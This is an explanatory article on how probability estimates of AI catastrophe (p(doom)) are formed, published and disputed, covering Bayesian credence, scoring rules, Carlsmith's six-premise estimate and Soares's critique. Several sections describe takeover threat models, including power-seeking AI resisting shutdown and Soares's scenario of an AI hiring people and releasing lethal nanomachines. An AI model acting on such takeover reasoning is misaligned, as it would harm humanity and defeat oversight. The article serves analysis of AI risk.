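# Probability estimates in debates about AI risk: how they are made, published and disputed

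## What does a probability of AI catastrophe mean, and who states one?

The claim "there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within ten years" is a subjective probability, a measure of how strongly a person believes that a single future event will happen. People debating AI risk usually call such a number p(doom), short for "probability of doom". AI researchers, heads of AI companies, forecasters and members of a few online forums publicly state and dispute these numbers, which range from zero to near certainty. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

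Events can refute a forecast outright only if it was 0% or 100%. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years. Survival would hardly refute that forecast, because the speaker thought it 90% likely, and extinction would not refute it outright either, because the speaker thought it unlikely but possible. Judging a forecast between 0% and 100% requires knowing what kind of quantity it is, how well the forecaster predicts in general, and which outcome the forecaster had in mind.

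### Credence and frequency

A frequency is a share of cases. A fair die shows a six in about one throw out of six, and an insurer can count how many forty-year-old drivers crash in a year. If a probability is a frequency, the 10% claim looks meaningless, since nobody can run the next decade a thousand times and count how many times humanity goes extinct.

A credence is a person's degree of belief that something is true, stated as a number from 0 to 1. A doctor who is 70% sure that a particular patient has appendicitis has a credence of 0.7, even though the patient either has it or does not. Bayesians treat credences as genuine probabilities, so they can assign a probability to an event that can happen only once.

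Their classic argument, which Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti worked out in the 1920s and 1930s, is based on betting. A person with a credence of 10% in some event should think 10 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. Someone whose credences are 10% for extinction within the decade and 95% for survival should therefore think $1.05 a fair price for a pair of tickets, one on each outcome. Exactly one of the tickets will pay $1, so buying both at that price guarantees a loss of 5 cents. Credences that obey the rules of probability never expose a person to a guaranteed loss of this kind. The argument shows that a person's credences must be consistent with each other, but not which credences to have, since 10% and 90% obey the rules and so do 60% and 40%.

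Evidence then changes a credence according to Bayes's rule, which is easiest to follow in odds. A credence of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. If someone learns a fact that is three times as likely in a world headed for catastrophe as in a safe one, the odds become 3 to 9, or 25%. Someone who started at 1% would move to about 3%, and someone who started at 50% would move to 75%. All three have reasoned correctly but still disagree widely, which is one reason arguments over p(doom) last so long.

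A credence also doesn't show how much evidence lies behind it. Someone may be 50% sure that a well-tested coin will land heads and 50% sure that the taller of two unknown boxers will win. A little news about the boxers will change the second number a lot, while ten more tosses will hardly change the first. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning AI pioneer whose own figure is 10–20%, told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". A wild guess is still a credence, but new evidence should change it easily. Outsiders tend to assume the number is firmer than that. Inside an AI laboratory 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, Axios noted, whereas most people would assume that a 10% chance of an aircraft disaster had been calculated from crash records.

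### Calibration and scoring rules

One forecast is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, so forecasters judge each other over many. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, a weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about one in ten of the days given a 10% chance of rain and about seven in ten of the days given a 70% chance.

Calibration alone is easy to achieve. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days will be wet. A scoring rule, a formula that grades a probability once the outcome is known, rewards both calibration and the ability to tell wet days from dry ones. Two scoring rules are in common use.

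The Brier score is (p − outcome)², where p is the forecast and the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A 10% forecast scores (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 if the event does not happen and (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 if it does. In the rainy town, the forecaster who always says 30% averages 0.21. An equally well-calibrated colleague who says 90% on a quarter of the days and 10% on the rest averages 0.09.

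The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. Scores closer to zero are better. A forecaster who gave an event a 10% probability scores ln 0.9, about −0.105, if it doesn't happen, and ln 0.1, about −2.303, if it does.

Under both the Brier and logarithmic rules, forecasters do best on average by stating the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes 10% and says 10%, the expected Brier score is 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09. Saying 0% instead gives 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.10, and saying 20% gives 0.1 × 0.64 + 0.9 × 0.04, which is also 0.10. The rules differ in how they treat very small probabilities. If the event happens, a forecast of 0.01% gets a Brier score of 0.9998, not much worse than the 0.81 for a forecast of 10%. The logarithmic scores for the same forecasts are −9.2 and −2.3, and a forecast of 0% scores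 minus infinity.

Both rules are hard to apply to human extinction, because only survivors can compute a score, and among survivors the lowest forecast always scores best. Surviving a decade would be only weak evidence for a 1% forecast over a 10% forecast. The two forecasts imply survival probabilities of 0.99 and 0.90, so survival favours the lower one by a factor of only 1.1. It would favour the 10% forecast over a 95% forecast for the same decade by a factor of 18. Waiting can therefore discredit the most pessimistic forecasts but leave most of the dispute unresolved.

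### Inside and outside views

Forecasters who cannot count repetitions of an event often begin with a reference class, the set of past cases from which they take a starting frequency. A bank that wants to know whether a new restaurant will survive three years can look at how many other new restaurants did. Reasoning from how similar cases turned out is called the outside view, and reasoning from the details of the particular case, such as the restaurant's cook, street and rent, is called the inside view.

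There is no generally accepted reference class for advanced AI. Earlier technologies never wiped out humanity, which suggests a probability near zero. One forum contributor considers the meeting of modern humans with the less capable Neanderthals, who disappeared, and the record of the first governments to train standing armies, which had to prevent coups by their own soldiers. Each choice gives a different starting probability. Estimating from the inside view is no easier, because it depends on arguments about machines that do not yet exist.

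People in these debates also use "inside view" more loosely, to mean the estimate someone reaches before giving any weight to what other informed people think. In June 2024, Hinton put his independent impression above 50% and his all-things-considered estimate, which took other people's views into account, at 10–20%. Isaac King (2024) says in *Stop talking about p(doom)* that the difference between these two kinds of estimate is a routine cause of misunderstanding.

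### The communities

LessWrong is a discussion forum founded in 2009 by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who also founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long argued that superhuman AI will probably kill everyone. Its members, and a wider circle who call themselves rationalists, try to correct errors in their own thinking, often with Bayesian tools. In the LessWrong post *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, one of them says the habit of stating probabilities belongs to "a culture that puts probabilities on things". Rationalists chiefly want numbers so that they can compare beliefs. The post recommends a range such as "somewhere between X and Y%" over words like "probably", because people mean different things by those words. In the replies, one reader wants numbers so that people can check whether their beliefs are consistent, while another sees a number as a summary of one's thoughts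 and finds little use in calculating with it.

The Effective Altruism Forum has many of the same contributors. Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to work out how a given amount of money or time can do the most good. They use probabilities of AI catastrophe to compare AI with pandemics, poverty and other problems that compete for the same funds. Robins (2025), in *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, gives another reason for estimating a probability. He does not claim to be confident that his answer is right, but he wants to lay out every assumption because doing so helps him think clearly and gives other people something definite to disagree with.

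Forecasting groups want probabilities that somebody can later score. The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran large forecasting tournaments on world politics in the 2010s and found that a small minority of participants did much better than the rest year after year. He called them superforecasters, and their measured record is on short-range questions. The website Metaculus collects and combines its users' forecasts, while users of Manifold trade play money on the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), where Tetlock is chief scientist, runs tournaments and expert panels on long-range risks. All of these require a question to have a resolution, meaning a stated criterion and a date by which somebody can settle it, so "Will AI cause doom?" would not qualify. This requirement makes forecasters more exact than most forum writers about what they are predicting, and it draws them towards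 questions that resolve soon.

Many of the people whose figures circulate most widely belong to none of these groups. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists estimates from 99.9%, given by the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, to 0%, given by the investor Marc Andreessen. It lists Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, at less than 0.01%. Grey and Segerie point out that there is no standard method for producing these numbers. Each figure combines one person's views on the pace of AI development, the difficulty of controlling the systems and the competence of governments. One person's estimate can also change a lot. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said in 2023 that his figure was above 80%, up from about 20% two years earlier, according to *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the campaign site If Anyone Builds It.

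### The term "p(doom)"

The earliest known use of "p(doom)" is in a LessWrong comment that a programmer named Tim Tyler wrote on 25 May 2009. Tyler, a sceptic, asked why people had so consistently overestimated p(doom), by which he meant the end of the world from any cause, not just AI. The exchange contains much of the later dispute about AI. Taking an outside view, Tyler argued that people have predicted the end for thousands of years and have always been wrong, and that those who raise the alarm gain attention and often have a plan to save the world. Other readers replied that the world's survival so far is no evidence, and that plausible ways for it to end now exist that did not exist before.

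Tyler used the term again in 2010, this time against an organisation that raised money to prevent AI disasters. A reader who later searched for other early examples found no further use before late 2021, when the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used it in a published discussion with Yudkowsky's institute. It is unknown whether Shah got it from Tyler. A 2023 *New York Times* article traced the term to a programmer in Boston. The Canadian newspaper L'Express repeats that article's date of 2009 and adds that Yudkowsky popularised the term.

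It is doubtful that Yudkowsky deserves credit for the term p(doom), at least as a matter of intent, because he has publicly asked people to stop using it. *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* reproduces a thread in which he complains that, after he had spent two decades telling acquaintances not to trade guesses about when advanced AI would arrive, they took up p(doom) for the same social purpose, as a sort of "weird astrological sign". He also objects that most people lack the training in calibration to give the number meaning, and that people with the same number may have very different models of what will happen. He would rather ask which minimum policy a person thinks would prevent extinction. Several readers found that harder to answer, because it was unclear whose policy he meant and how much remaining risk would still count as prevention. One respondent held him partly responsible for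 the term because an earlier essay of his had described humanity's chances as remote in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds. Yudkowsky answered that the essay was about changing those odds and never gave a figure.

The term p(doom) spread beyond the forums after March 2023, when OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 and well-known scientists, including Hinton, began to warn of the dangers. By July, AI experts were asking each other "What's your p(doom)?", a question that ABC News' *AI's dark in-joke* (2023) treated as half joke and half serious. The question became a conversation opener at parties in the San Francisco Bay Area. Two years later, Crouse (2025), in *AI p(doom) Debate Ranges From Superintelligence to Human Extinction*, described the term as something people had once considered a joke.

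King argues that p(doom) has become a badge of membership, with some people giving a high figure to show which side they are on. He says outsiders who find both the topic and the percentages strange reject both. He would give explicit probabilities only to listeners who are used to them and tell everyone else "it's risky". Readers can also easily lose track of who gave an estimate when the number is quoted alone. L'Express attributes the 10% figure of September 2026 to Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher whose resignation set off the public alarm, while Axios attributes it to Hubinger.

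### One number, several outcomes

"Doom" has at least three common meanings. The narrowest is human extinction. A wider one adds permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but never regain control of their future. This is close to what philosophers call an existential catastrophe, which is extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A third, used in some forecasting questions, is the death of a tenth of humanity, a disaster from which the rest could recover. Grey and Segerie use about the same threshold for a "catastrophic" risk, but they count everyone affected, not only those killed.

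The choice matters more than it may seem. The table gives the credences of two imaginary people, assuming few people die if disempowerment occurs.

| | Mara | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies | 2% | 18% |
| People survive but lose control for good | 18% | 2% |
| At least a tenth of humanity dies, the rest recover | 5% | 5% |
| None of these | 75% | 75% |
| p(doom), meaning extinction | 2% | 18% |
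| p(doom), meaning extinction or permanent disempowerment | 20% | 20% |
| p(doom), meaning the death of at least a tenth of humanity | 7% | 23% |

Suppose Mara and Tom both use "doom" to include disempowerment, and each gives it a 20% probability. They seem to agree, but Mara expects that if things go wrong, people will most likely live on under machines, while Tom expects them to die. Ines shares all of Mara's beliefs but says 2%, because she uses "doom" only for extinction.

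A reader of King's post imagines two people who both consider disempowerment very likely. One gives a probability of 90%, thinking of disempowerment, and the other gives 5%, thinking of extinction. They actually disagree about whether disempowerment is worth accepting, which is not clear from their numbers. The forum post *Taboo P(doom)* describes two people who give the same figure but fear different outcomes. One fears that machines will take humans apart for their atoms, and the other fears a slow loss of influence in which nobody dies and everyone may live quite well. Preventing these outcomes would require different policies. Some people report a p(doom) near zero while expecting AI to kill almost everybody, because they think it would keep a few thousand humans alive for study.

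Paul Christiano, who used to lead research at OpenAI on alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend), has given different probabilities for different outcomes. Bove (2023), in *OpenAI's former top safety researcher says there's a '10 to 20% chance'*, reported his estimate for an AI takeover that leaves many or most humans dead. On the same day, another newspaper's headline gave his estimate as 50%. Both reports were fair, because Christiano had written a week earlier that he gave about 20% to a takeover by AI and roughly even odds to humanity irreversibly spoiling its future within ten years of building powerful AI. Grey and Segerie list his estimate as 46%, in the same column as estimates from people who meant extinction.

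Dates cause the same confusion. King separates the chance that AI kills everyone within 5 to 10 years from the chance that it does so within 80 to 200 years. If the danger were the same in every decade, 10% per decade would compound to about 65% over a century, and 10% over a century would be only about 1% per decade. Hardly anyone believes the danger is that even. In one older scenario, a single system becomes overwhelmingly powerful soon after AI reaches human level, so nearly all the risk falls in the few years after that point. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Stop talking about p(doom)* describes people who think that current language models will never reach human level, but that whatever eventually does will be hard to control. They can consistently give a low figure for 2030 and a high one for 2100. Other speakers name no date. Axios quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's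 chief executive, as giving a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which leaves both the outcome and the deadline open.

Finally, some numbers are conditional forecasts, which assume that some other event happens. King lists two among the common meanings of p(doom), the chance of dying soon after human-level AI arrives and the chance of dying soon after superintelligence does. Two people can have the same overall figure of 10% if one thinks human-level AI is certain to arrive this century and 10% likely to kill everyone, while the other gives it a 20% chance of arriving and a 50% chance of killing everyone if it does. They would disagree about nearly every question of AI policy. The assumption can also concern what people do. *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* asks readers to give one figure for superintelligence built soon with present methods and another for the future all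 things considered, because the difficulty of the technical problem and the competence of the people facing it are separate questions. Some people who report a low p(doom) think the technology is extremely dangerous and expect governments to stop it in time for that reason.

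## How do forum writers arrive at a number?

Some forum writers form an overall judgement of the danger and put a figure on it. Others break the path to catastrophe into steps, estimate the probability of each step and multiply the results. Still others assume catastrophe will happen unless something specific prevents it, and estimate how likely the prevention is.

An estimate can depend heavily on both the method and the beliefs that go into it. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) multiplied six probabilities and got about 5%. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute put his own probabilities into a shorter version of the same argument and got 77%.

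### Overall judgement

Paul Christiano's two best-known figures, 20% and 46%, come from a longer list he posted in April 2023. Young (2023), in *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model*, reproduced the list and turned it into diagrams.

Christiano puts the probability of an AI takeover at 22%. That includes 15% for a takeover by systems that humans build. The other 7% is for the case in which those systems leave humans in control but build smarter successors, one of which takes over.

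He estimates a 20% chance that most humans will die within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. This consists of 11% from AI takeover and 9% from other causes, such as more destructive war or terrorism.

The 46% is the estimated probability that humanity irreversibly spoils its future within the same ten years. It is the sum of 22% for takeover, 9% for mass death without a takeover, and 15% for everything else that could go permanently wrong while technology changes very fast, such as a lasting dystopia or unwise commitments. The 11% for deaths in a takeover is not added separately because the 22% already includes it.

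Of the 46% risk, 24 percentage points come from causes other than takeover, so they would remain even with a perfect method of keeping AI under control. The split can still omit some outcomes. One of Young's readers imagined an immortal dictator who uses AI to rule for a thousand years and then mellows or loses interest. That future is hardly good, but it isn't irreversibly spoiled.

Christiano gave few reasons for the individual figures. He called them best guesses, meant to communicate what he believes, and said only the 15% had much to do with his own work. He said he might answer 50% one day and 33% or 66% the next, without having learned anything in between. He suggested readers treat the numbers as having half a significant figure.

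After reaching a number alone, a person may adjust it because other informed people disagree or because their own reasoning may be biased. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why* describes one such adjustment. A year before the post, its writer had assigned probabilities to 11 claims, including that making superintelligent AI safe is a tractable problem and that AI will not try to conquer the universe. Together they implied a p(doom) of about 37.5%. The writer thought this was far too high, applied several corrections for bias and for considerations that the claims did not capture, and ended at 3.38%. The corrections reduced the odds of doom by a factor of about 17, so anyone who wants to dispute the 3.38% has to examine them as well as the claims. The writer later arrived at 17.42%, partly by changing the probabilities of some of the claims.

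Adjusting towards other people's views works badly if those people are not a fair sample. Carlsmith noted that the friends and colleagues he most often discussed AI risk with were mostly already worried about it, so their agreement with him was weaker evidence than it felt like. He also had a general sense that detailed visions of the future usually turn out wrong. He tried to allow for both doubts in his probabilities, but admitted he could do so only hazily.

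### Multiplying along a chain

Carlsmith wrote his report at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. The report concerns the danger that people will build very capable planning systems with the wrong goals, and that those systems may try to gain power over humans and resist attempts to stop them. They might do so because a system that makes plans can pursue almost any goal more effectively if it has more money, computing power or influence.

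He limits the argument to what he calls APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. They make and carry out plans based on a model of the world, and that model is accurate enough to represent what they would gain from having power.

The table shows his six premises, all with a deadline of 2070. Each probability assumes that the premises above it are true. The last column shows what the final answer would be if that premise alone were ten percentage points more likely.

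| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Product so far | Final answer with ten points more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 5.9% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 5.8% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% | 6.4% |
| Some of them seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 5.9% |
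| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | 6.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 5.4% (at 100%) |

Carlsmith based the 65% for the first premise on his own forecast of AI progress, which drew on research at Open Philanthropy and on expert opinion. He invited readers to substitute their own figure. He gave the second premise 80% because planning and strategic awareness seem useful for many of the tasks people want AI to do. He left the remaining 20% mainly for the possibility that collections of specialised systems will do those tasks equally well.

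He found the third premise the hardest to estimate and settled on 40%. He expected it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power under any circumstances, but a system only has to behave well in the circumstances it actually meets. Training against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and ordinary testing should reveal many problems before release.

If that premise holds, many companies and governments, some of them careless, will be tempted to use flawed systems. Carlsmith therefore put the chance of more than $1 trillion in damage, roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, at 65%. He didn't go higher mainly because smaller accidents would probably come first and give people a chance to respond. He put the chance of that damage growing into the disempowerment of nearly everyone at 40%, because the world might still get the problem under control. He had not thought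 much about the final premise, but considered it very likely that an unintended loss of human control would be a catastrophe for the long-term future.

Changing any single premise by ten points does not change the answer much. The premises at 40% have the most influence, because ten points is a quarter of 40 but only an eighth of 80. Changes in the same direction multiply, though. Raising every premise by ten points, and the last to 100%, gives 12.7%, while lowering them all by ten gives 1.6%. So someone who disagrees only slightly with Carlsmith about each premise can end up with more than twice his estimate of the risk, or less than a third of it.

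When Carlsmith entered his own low and high estimates, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. Some writers give each step a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Bates did this in *Dissolving AI Risk* and reached a best estimate of 1.6%.

The product also leaves out some of the risk, because AI could disempower humanity even if one of the premises is false. For example, somebody might release a dangerous system by accident or build one out of curiosity. Carlsmith said he would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

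### Why Carlsmith doubled his estimate

In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note to the report saying that his estimate was now above 10%. He explained in a later essay that, soon after publishing, he had noticed a problem with his numbers. He had given 65% to the first premise, so an overall risk of 5% meant a risk of about 8% once APS systems became possible. He was in effect predicting that he would look at perhaps billions of machines better than any human at science, strategy and persuasion, and feel 92% sure that things would be fine. He expected to be much more frightened than that.

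The inconsistency matters because a Bayesian's credence today should equal the average of the credences she might have later, weighted by how likely she is to have each. Suppose someone is 80% sure that a coming AI model will be alarmingly intelligent. If it is, her p(doom) will be 50%, and if it isn't, 10%. Her p(doom) today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. But the model is still an abstraction to her, so she guesses that her p(doom) after seeing it would be only 20%, and arrives at 18% today. When the model proves as intelligent as she expected, her p(doom) jumps to 50%, though she has learned almost nothing new.

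A predictable rise in an estimate can be reasonable. Carlsmith borrows an example from the researcher Katja Grace, in which someone in a boat is 80% sure that there is a waterfall ahead and thinks that one waterfall in ten is deadly. The risk of dying is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign a mile downstream will say so. The boater should expect to pass no sign and to raise their estimate to 10%. In the same way, the arrival of APS systems should by itself have moved Carlsmith from 5% to 8%. In general, nobody should think there is more than a 1 in x chance that their credence will multiply by x. Someone at 5% should therefore give at most a 10% chance to ever reaching 50%.

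Carlsmith acknowledges a weakness in this reasoning, which is that future fear is not always a good guide. People who are afraid of flying know that they will think a crash more likely once they are on board, but that gives them no reason to think so now. He decided to trust his future self anyway, because by then he will have seen much more of AI. His explanation for the revision therefore rests mostly on a prediction about his own reaction, and less on a new argument about any one premise.

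### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks that chains of probabilities like Carlsmith's tend to produce estimates that are much too low, and calls the mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. His best-known example is a 2015 forecast by Nate Silver, an election forecaster, who listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican candidate for president. With a 50% chance at each stage, Trump's chance of winning the nomination came to about 2%, but he won it.

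In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Jeff Kaufman (2016) quotes Yudkowsky's explanation of why multiplying the probabilities of many stages can give too low an estimate. According to Yudkowsky, people often estimate the later stages without considering what they would have learned if the earlier ones had happened. For example, a forecaster who doubted that Trump could win the early contests should assume he is a stronger candidate than expected when estimating his chances after winning them. People also overlook other routes to the same outcome. And because they are reluctant to give very high probabilities, someone can make almost anything look unlikely by listing enough stages.

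The first error can be large. Suppose making AI safe is equally likely to be hard or easy, and a catastrophe requires three failures, each with a 90% chance if the problem is hard and a 10% chance if it is easy. Each failure is then 50% likely overall, and multiplying the three as if they were independent gives 12.5%. But the failures tend to happen together, so the true risk is half of 0.9³ plus half of 0.1³, or 36.5%. The correct probabilities to multiply are 50%, 82% and 89%, because each failure is evidence that the problem is hard, which makes the next failure more likely.

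Soares thought Carlsmith had made this kind of mistake. He argued that someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about every step will give each one a probability of around one half, so a chain of n steps will come out near 1 in 2ⁿ. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the results for three steps (12.5%) and six steps (about 1.6%), which made Soares suspect that the method had produced the number.

In his report, Carlsmith stated each probability on the assumption that the earlier premises were true, so he did not make the error of multiplying unconditional probabilities. He may still have updated too little on that assumption. His probabilities do not rise along the chain as they do in the example above, and the fifth falls back to 40%. In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith said he was considering raising the fifth, because if AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage, it may be able to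 do far worse. Doubling that probability to 80% would by itself raise the total to about 10%.

He found the point about alternative routes less convincing. He agreed that such routes exist, but thought that nearly every AI takeover scenario involves most of his premises, and doubted that the exceptions made up even half of the risk. If they made up half, the total would double to about 10%.

Carlsmith's appendix has a version of his argument with three premises instead of six. He gave 65% to APS systems becoming possible, 35% to safe ones being much harder to build, and 20% to the unsafe ones causing an existential catastrophe. The product is 4.6%, slightly lower than his six-premise estimate. If reluctance to give high probabilities had determined his answer, halving the number of premises should have raised it a lot. But this is only weak evidence that it didn't, because he already knew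 his first answer and had tried to keep his numbers consistent.

Soares tried both versions too. His quick estimates for the three premises were 85%, 95% and 95%, which gave him 77%. With six premises he got 69%, which was lower, as he had predicted, but only by 8 points.

The number of stages therefore explains little of the gap between 5% and 77%. Soares and Carlsmith disagree mostly about AI and how well people would respond to its failures. In the three-premise versions, Soares gives about 1.3 times Carlsmith's probability that the systems will be possible by 2070, 2.7 times his probability that safe ones will be much harder to build, and almost 5 times his probability that the unsafe ones would cause an existential catastrophe.

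People who defend chains also point out that some outcomes require several things to go wrong. Carlsmith's example is the claim that someone will win the lottery next New Year's Day and then be struck by lightning while being eaten by a shark. Anyone who estimates the probability of that without considering each part is likely to overestimate it. He made the same point in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, replying that leaving a claim whole can hide how many things it requires. On this view, a long and specific story about the future should get a lower probability, calculated by multiplying the probabilities of its steps.

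Yudkowsky had called one of Kaufman's own posts an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" case of the fallacy. The post estimated the chance that cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later, would work. Kaufman answered that he had used conditional probabilities and knew of no other way cryonics could work that would add much to the estimate. He had also wanted cryonics to work, and had decided in advance what probability would persuade him to sign up. He admitted that it is hard to imagine oneself several surprising steps into the future, and that an early version of his model had so many categories of "other" problems that they alone gave a 75% chance of failure. But he thought that people usually make better estimates by going through the steps. Businesses go through the steps to estimate what share of visitors will become customers, and he thought this gave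 them much better results than a single guess.

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes the opposite trick, in which someone makes an event look likely by adding up many ways it could happen. Small overestimates add up over a long list of routes, just as small underestimates compound when a writer multiplies the probabilities of many steps. Suppose a writer lists ten mutually exclusive routes to catastrophe and gives each a 5% chance, for a total of 50%. If the true figure for each is 2%, the total should be 20%.

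### Starting from a default

Soares's deeper objection was that Carlsmith had made catastrophe, but not survival, depend on a long list of conditions. In Carlsmith's argument, catastrophe requires six things to happen, and humanity is safe if any one of them doesn't. Soares reversed this by supposing that humanity survives until 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and AI researchers take it seriously and deal with it competently. Someone trying to be suitably uncertain might give these conditions 50%, 75% and 60%, which makes the chance of survival only 22.5%. These were not Soares's own probabilities. He used them to show that a cautious person can arrive at either a low or a high risk, depending on which outcome requires several things to happen.

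Yudkowsky and Soares hold that catastrophe is the default once anyone builds superhuman AI with anything like present methods, a view summed up in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In his comments on Carlsmith, Soares gives several reasons for it:

- Destroying humanity is easier than protecting it. To end the danger, people would have to use AI in some way that stops every other AI from doing the same harm, and keep the future in good hands. An AI that is indifferent to humans has many cruder options, such as tiny machines that spread into everyone's bloodstream and then kill everyone at once.
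- Designing such weapons is mainly a matter of thinking well enough. An AI with an internet connection could get money anonymously and hire people for the physical work.
- The ability is likely to come suddenly. Getting 90% of the way through the design of a working nanomachine does not give someone 90% of its power.
- Governments will waste any warning they get. Soares called Covid-19 a $10 trillion warning about pandemics, and bet that it would not lead even to a worldwide ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous.

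The economists Growiec and Prettner (2026) start from a similar default in *The Economics of p(doom)*. Their scenarios depend on whether AI comes to do all economically valuable work better than people, whether it takes over the most important decisions, whether its goals are compatible with human flourishing, and, if not, whether it would cause human extinction. They expect some kind of takeover once such AI exists, because firms that keep slower human decision-makers will lose to firms that do not. Whether the takeover ends in abundance or catastrophe depends mainly on the AI's goals. They think getting the goals right will be hard, partly because people cannot fully describe what they value and partly because, as Yudkowsky and Soares argue, there will be no second chance after a failure. Even so, they describe the probabilities as highly uncertain.

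The choice of default changes who has to give reasons. Starting from Carlsmith's chain, a worried person has to show that every step is likely, whereas starting from Soares's default, an unworried person has to explain what will prevent the catastrophe. One participant in *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* made this reversal by pointing out that a 5% risk means 95% confidence that there will be no such disaster by 2070, which is a lot of confidence. The same arithmetic applies to high estimates. Soares's 77% leaves only 23% for all the ways humanity might avoid this catastrophe, including those nobody has thought of. He says most of his hope comes from surprises of that kind.

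The default itself needs support, and Carlsmith questioned several parts of it. He saw no reason why survival should require all three of Soares's conditions. If humanity had even a 20% chance of surviving when they weren't all met, the estimate in the example would rise from 22.5% to 38%. He also doubted that dangerous abilities would appear all at once, since the first aeroplanes flew only short distances and improved over many years. He thought people would learn from releasing AI systems in limited settings first. He also noted that Three Mile Island and Chernobyl provoked a strong reaction, although they were much smaller disasters than Covid-19. If an AI killed 50 million people and the world only just managed to stop it, he expected research bans and perhaps threats of war against countries that continued.

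Soares agreed that an attack on that scale might change people's minds, but he didn't expect one. He thought that an AI able to kill 50 million people could probably kill everyone, and that the range of ability in between was narrow. This is one of their main disagreements. Carlsmith's lower probabilities for the later steps make sense if AI spends years at a level where its failures are visible and survivable, because society then has time to correct them, but not if it passes through that level in weeks.

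Christiano also disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about how likely AI takeover is by default, though his estimates are much higher than Carlsmith's. In the discussion of his list, one commenter put the risk at 95% or more if governments and companies do little that works. Christiano estimated about a 50% chance that AI systems built by humans would take over if nobody tried to prevent it, compared with 15% given the efforts he expects. He had not seen a convincing argument either way on whether takeover was a very strong default. He also warned that "no effort" is hard to define, because companies have ordinary commercial reasons to make products that do what customers want.

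In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, the competitive forecaster Eli Lifland objected that Carlsmith asks only whether humanity avoids a catastrophe. Lifland would ask whether humanity reaches a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. A world that gets to 2070 unharmed, but with dangerous AI still spreading and no reliable way to control it, would pass Carlsmith's test but not Lifland's. Lifland thought Carlsmith's way of dividing up the problem might lead both Carlsmith and his readers to underestimate the risk.

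### How writers publish and revise their numbers

Many of these estimates first appear in a forum or blog post, and the comments often contain as much reasoning as the post itself. Soares's comments on Carlsmith were private at first. The published version includes Carlsmith's replies between the paragraphs, along with summaries of some of Soares's answers, so a reader can see which premise each objection concerns.

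Other people then collect the numbers in lists. Scott Alexander's blog post *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (March 2023) listed eight, from 2% for the computer scientist Scott Aaronson to over 90% for Yudkowsky. Some were individual views and others were group averages or medians. Alexander noted that the 50% from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, answered "a somewhat related question". He listed Christiano at 10–20%, a month before Christiano published his own breakdown.

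Writers record changes of mind in different ways. Carlsmith left his original six probabilities in place and added dated notes with the higher figure, so readers can still check the old calculation. But he did not publish six new probabilities in the report, so readers cannot see which premises he would now change. The writer who went from 3.38% to 17.42% published a new post. The two decimal places in those figures come from the multiplication and overstate how precisely the risk is known, since the estimate rose fivefold within a year.

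To specify an estimate well, a writer states the outcome, the deadline, the assumptions, and whether they have adjusted the number for what others believe. If the number comes from a calculation, the writer should also give the intermediate probabilities, a date, and some idea of how much the answer varies from day to day.

Carlsmith's estimate meets most of these requirements. It covers existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070, excludes catastrophes in which humans misuse AI that obeys them, and comes with its premises and a range. Because the premises are public, other people can assign their own probabilities to them. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2023) reports that the forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters to do this. But Carlsmith had warned in the original report that the premises were not precise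 enough for a prediction market. Two forecasters could agree on every event between now and 2070 and still disagree about whether safe systems had been "much harder" to build.

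## What rules of disagreement do these communities follow?

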